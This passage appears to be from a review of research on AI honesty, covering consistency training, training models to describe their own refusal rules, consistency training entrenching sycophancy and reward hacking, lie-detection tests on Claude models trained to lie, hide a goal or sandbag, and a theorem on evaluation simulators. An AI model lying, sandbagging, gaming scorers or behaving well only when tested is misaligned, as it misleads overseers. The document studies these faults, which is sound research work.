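The gains depended on the model, the task and the version of FLORA. For Qwen-3.5-9B on the same exercises, labelled examples alone gave a higher AUROC (0.941) than FLORA did (0.889). On the task of following detailed instructions, the version that did best on programming made Gemma-2-9b-it perform worse than it did with no training. All of these figures concern rankings of fixed lists of answers, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any effect on the answer a model would give first, which is the one a user sees.

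### Consistency as a general aim

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should optimise for consistency much more widely. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only in a comparison. A flattering answer may look reasonable until someone asks the same question without stating an opinion. Pres and colleagues therefore propose adding a second term to the usual training objective:

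total = usual objective + λ × average of φ

The function φ takes two or more answers and returns 0 if they are consistent and −1 if they aren't, while λ sets the weight given to consistency. By changing φ, a developer can require the same answer whatever the user's opinion, or require a model that learns a new fact to reject statements that contradict it. Other choices of φ compare a model's descriptions of itself with its behavior. One of these checks calibration, but that requires an answer key, so training a model only to make its answers consistent with each other can't make it calibrated.

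One objection is that this only moves the difficulty into writing φ. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than producing consistent ones, so existing models can do the judging. That seems reasonable when the responses give conflicting birth dates, but it is less convincing when a model has to judge whether its behaviour fits a loosely worded description of itself.

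They also accept that a model could avoid contradicting itself by never saying anything definite, so they recommend combining consistency training with training that rewards helpful, specific answers. They leave open how much performance a model would lose on tasks where it should respond differently in different contexts.

A model under strong pressure to be consistent might learn a general representation of what it is and what it tends to do, because this is more efficient than learning a separate description for every situation. That could supply the self-model whose absence makes reports of past beliefs so doubtful. But some researchers worry that it would also help a model recognise when someone is testing it, and behave well only then. Pres and colleagues answer that models able to describe their own behaviour should be easier to oversee, and that a model trained to do so might report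 its intention to deceive. This assumes that the training produces honest descriptions, when it might instead produce descriptions that fit whatever behaviour the developers observed.

### Fitting reports to behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tried the idea on self-descriptions. They ask a model how it behaves, then use a separate prompt to have it do the thing it described. A program or another model scores how well the description predicts the behaviour. Training can then change the description, the behaviour or both.

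In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write out flips of 100 named coins, each with its own chance of heads between 10% and 90%. For half of the coins, they also taught it to state that chance. For the other half, the model could produce the flips but couldn't accurately state the chance of heads. Across the 40 of these coins later used in Self-CTRL training, its stated chances had an R² of −0.23 against its own flips. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and always guessing the average would score 0, so the model did worse than guessing the average.

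The training then rewarded each stated chance q by how probable it made the flips:

reward = heads × ln q + tails × ln(1 − q)

If the model flips seven heads and three tails, stating 0.7 scores −6.11, stating 0.5 scores −6.93 and stating 0.9 scores −7.65, so the best report matches its behaviour. R² rose to 0.65 on the 40 coins, and from 0.24 to 0.64 on ten coins left out of training, about as high as for a model that had learned from the true chances. So a model can learn to report a quantity that governs its own behaviour without anyone telling it the value. These results don't establish how. The model might read off a stored number, or imagine some flips and count them.

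The other experiment tested whether a model's stated rules for refusing requests matched its behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct said it wouldn't respond to requests involving stereotypes or discrimination, then complied when a user wanted an argument for ignoring non-western thinkers. Pres and colleagues had a Gemini model read each rule and write new requests that Llama should refuse if the rule was accurate. Llama refused only 36% of them. After training that fitted the rules to its behaviour, it refused 92%, and it still accepted nearly all the requests that it should accept according to its rules.

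Fitting the behaviour to the rules instead raised that figure only to 62%, but made the model safer. In a test, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 15% to 0.5%, though refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. A developer who wants better behaviour might choose this option. But changing the behaviour may also change what the model believes, so anyone trying to measure its existing beliefs should train the report instead.

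In early versions of Self-CTRL, the model tended to collapse into saying that it followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. That principle never conflicted with anything the model did, but it was useless for predicting what the model would do. The researchers prevented this by requiring each rule to state what the model would refuse, what it would provide and under what conditions. They also used several judges with different ethical outlooks, because such judges tend to disagree about vague rules but not precise ones.

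The training prompts also mattered, because Qwen3-8B complied with so many requests that the training contained almost no refusals, and a vague rule scored as well as a precise one. A model's descriptions of its beliefs could have the same problem. If a model says "I believe what the evidence supports", it will never contradict itself, but a tester won't learn what it believes.

### When training entrenches a fault

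Consistency training has another drawback if the model settles on a bad answer. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven methods to 108 open models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some methods trained the model on its most confident answer or on its revision of a draft. Others trained it to respond the same way with and without a biasing remark in the prompt.

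The effects depended on the fault. Among the methods that train a model on answers it has selected or revised, 63% of runs reduced reward hacking, but only 25% reduced sycophancy. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The sycophantic models would, for example, confirm a user's false claim that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6). One method that makes a model's activations match across prompts lowered the rate of reward hacking by 55 percentage points but raised the rate of sycophancy by 19.

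Africa and Mani suggest that training for consistency removes erratic faults and strengthens stable ones. A majority vote, though not one of their seven methods, shows how this could happen. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 30% of the time, that answer wins a vote among three samples about 22% of the time. If the model gives it 70% of the time, it wins about 78% of the time. Training on the winners would therefore make the model give the wrong answer less often in the first case and more often in the second.

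The experiments support this only in part. Reward hacking did vary much more between models than sycophancy, which followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. But training a model on its own most likely answer to each prompt, with no selection, also reduced reward hacking, so comparing answers can't have been the main cause. The same training barely changed sycophancy, but several methods that selected or revised answers increased it.

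Models with ordinary post-training were largely protected. Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 percentage points in the pre-trained Llama models but hardly changed in the versions trained as assistants. The faults were also artificial, so we can't predict from these figures what would happen to a commercial model. The results do show that a developer can't assume making a model more consistent is harmless.

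Training a model on answers that agree with each other would also reinforce a false belief it holds consistently, such as that Bruce Willis's real first name is John. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more medical errors, which fits this pattern but doesn't show that consistency training caused the errors.

### Training for honest reports

A model can be consistent and still say things it believes to be false. In the Anthropic study *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) looked for methods that make models more honest. They counted any statement the model believes to be false as a lie, whereas the MASK benchmark also requires intent.

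To call a false statement a lie, the researchers need some evidence that the model knows it is false. They used five settings that provide this evidence in different ways.

| Setting | What the model misreports | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | A fact that its assigned role gives it a reason to misstate | It gives a different answer without the pressure |
| Harm Pressure | The answer to a multiple-choice question, when the user implies a harmful purpose | It answers correctly when the question is neutral |
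| Password Lock | The solution to a maths problem, unless the prompt contains a password | It usually solves the problem with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Whether it has received a coded instruction | It follows such instructions in other answers |
| Auditing game | A hidden goal of exploiting biases in the system that scores its answers | The researchers trained it to have the goal |

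The first two settings use Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Anthropic released it, and the others use Claude models trained to lie or to hide what they know. The last two are especially useful for studying self-reports. In the auditing game, for instance, the model had learned that its scorer gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and it gave false reasons for adding chocolate. The researchers had trained the goal into the model, so they knew it existed without relying on the model's own report.

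Wang and colleagues allowed methods to learn only from unrelated material, not from labelled examples from the test settings, because honesty matters most where nobody can check the answer. The best method trained the models to respond honestly to prompts that encouraged deception, which raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%. Adding instructions to be honest raised it to 65%. The starting rate was lower than the models' normal rate of honesty because the researchers had chosen questions that tended to produce lies. In the Harm Pressure setting, it was zero by design.

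The models became more truthful even though the training contained none of the facts in question, so they must already have had the information. This supports the claim that many of their earlier statements were lies. Still, about a third of the responses remained dishonest under the best combination of methods.

Asking a model whether its own statements were true detected lies with an average AUROC of 0.82. Asking a version trained to be honest raised this to 0.88. More complicated methods, including truth probes, did worse than simple prompting and fine-tuning. The models had been trained to make particular false statements, but not to defend them when someone else quoted them later. A model trained more thoroughly to deceive might also defend its lies, so 0.82 could be too optimistic for it.

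In the Password Lock setting, it is unclear whether Claude's wrong solutions count as lies. The researchers trained Claude to imitate a weaker model when there was no password, so it might believe those solutions, or have different beliefs with and without the password. When they showed it the solutions again, still without the password, it separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.87. They also had Claude write the user's next message, and this imagined user got it to admit a mistake after 77% of wrong solutions and 40% of right ones. These results are reasonable evidence that Claude often recognised its errors afterwards, though it may not have recognised them while writing the solutions.

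### What feedback can't guarantee

Developers train models to be honest by rewarding honest answers where they can check them, and hope that the models will also be honest where they can't. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that feedback on behaviour can't guarantee this generalisation, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

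They introduce the problem with an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The developers want to know whether the sun was shining, which the reports don't record. The AI may be able to infer this better than they can, because it has learned more about how weather works. But since the developers don't know the true answer, they can only reward the AI for matching their own best guess.

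An answer y is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the AI's own best guess. If o stands for what the AI observes, the honest answer satisfies this condition for every alternative ŷ:

P_AI(y | o) ≥ P_AI(ŷ | o)

Friedl and colleagues show that if an AI is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Rewarding correct answers is therefore a sensible way to encourage honesty. But the same rewards go to what they call an *evaluation simulator*, an AI that gives the answer the evaluator would judge to be correct.

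They illustrate the difference with an AI that checks computer code, but we can also extend the weather example to show it. Suppose that all the training reports come from a region where warm, dry days are sunny and all other days are cloudy. The developers use this pattern to infer whether it was sunny, and they are always right. An honest reporter and an evaluation simulator would both get full marks, so the training doesn't favour either one. Later, a report arrives from a mountain station on a cold, dry day. The honest reporter's answer is that the sun was probably shining, based on how mountain weather differs. The simulator's answer is that it wasn't, because the developers would conclude that from the temperature.

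The proof has the same structure. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere, a training method based only on performance may produce a system with either goal. The problem is worse if the evaluators make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. If the developers regularly marked cold, sunny days as cloudy, an honest reporter would lose points on those days, so any AI with the best possible score would be a simulator.

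The theorem assumes that the evaluator is wrong in some situation outside the training data, which is nearly always true, and that the AI performs optimally throughout the training conditions. It also assumes that the AI and the developers describe the world with the same set of variables, so that a question about sunshine means the same thing to both. Friedl and colleagues point out that without this last assumption it would be hard even to say what an honest answer was.

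The most important assumption is that the training method doesn't favour any of the systems that perform equally well. Real methods probably do, since some solutions are easier to learn than others. If an honest reporter is easier to learn than a simulator of the developers' judgement, training may usually produce an honest reporter. If the developers judge by a simple rule of thumb, the simulator may be easier to learn. The theorem shows only that a simulator is possible, not how likely it is. Wang and colleagues' results are some evidence that honesty generalises to unfamiliar settings, though incompletely.

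Training for consistency doesn't remove the ambiguity, because an evaluation simulator's answers, verdicts and decisions would all agree too. It would say that the mountain was cloudy, approve that answer when asked about it, and bet on it if the evaluators also judged its bets.

The theorem doesn't cover methods that look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. A developer might find the part of the network that represents the sunshine and reward answers that match it. But a probe trained on the developers' labels faces the same ambiguity, since it could learn to detect what the developers would accept instead of what the network represents. To tell which it has learned, researchers need cases where the evaluators would be wrong and someone else knows the truth, such as the coded instructions in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The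 probe must also keep working when it is used in training, because a model rewarded for satisfying a lie detector may learn to lie in ways the detector misses.
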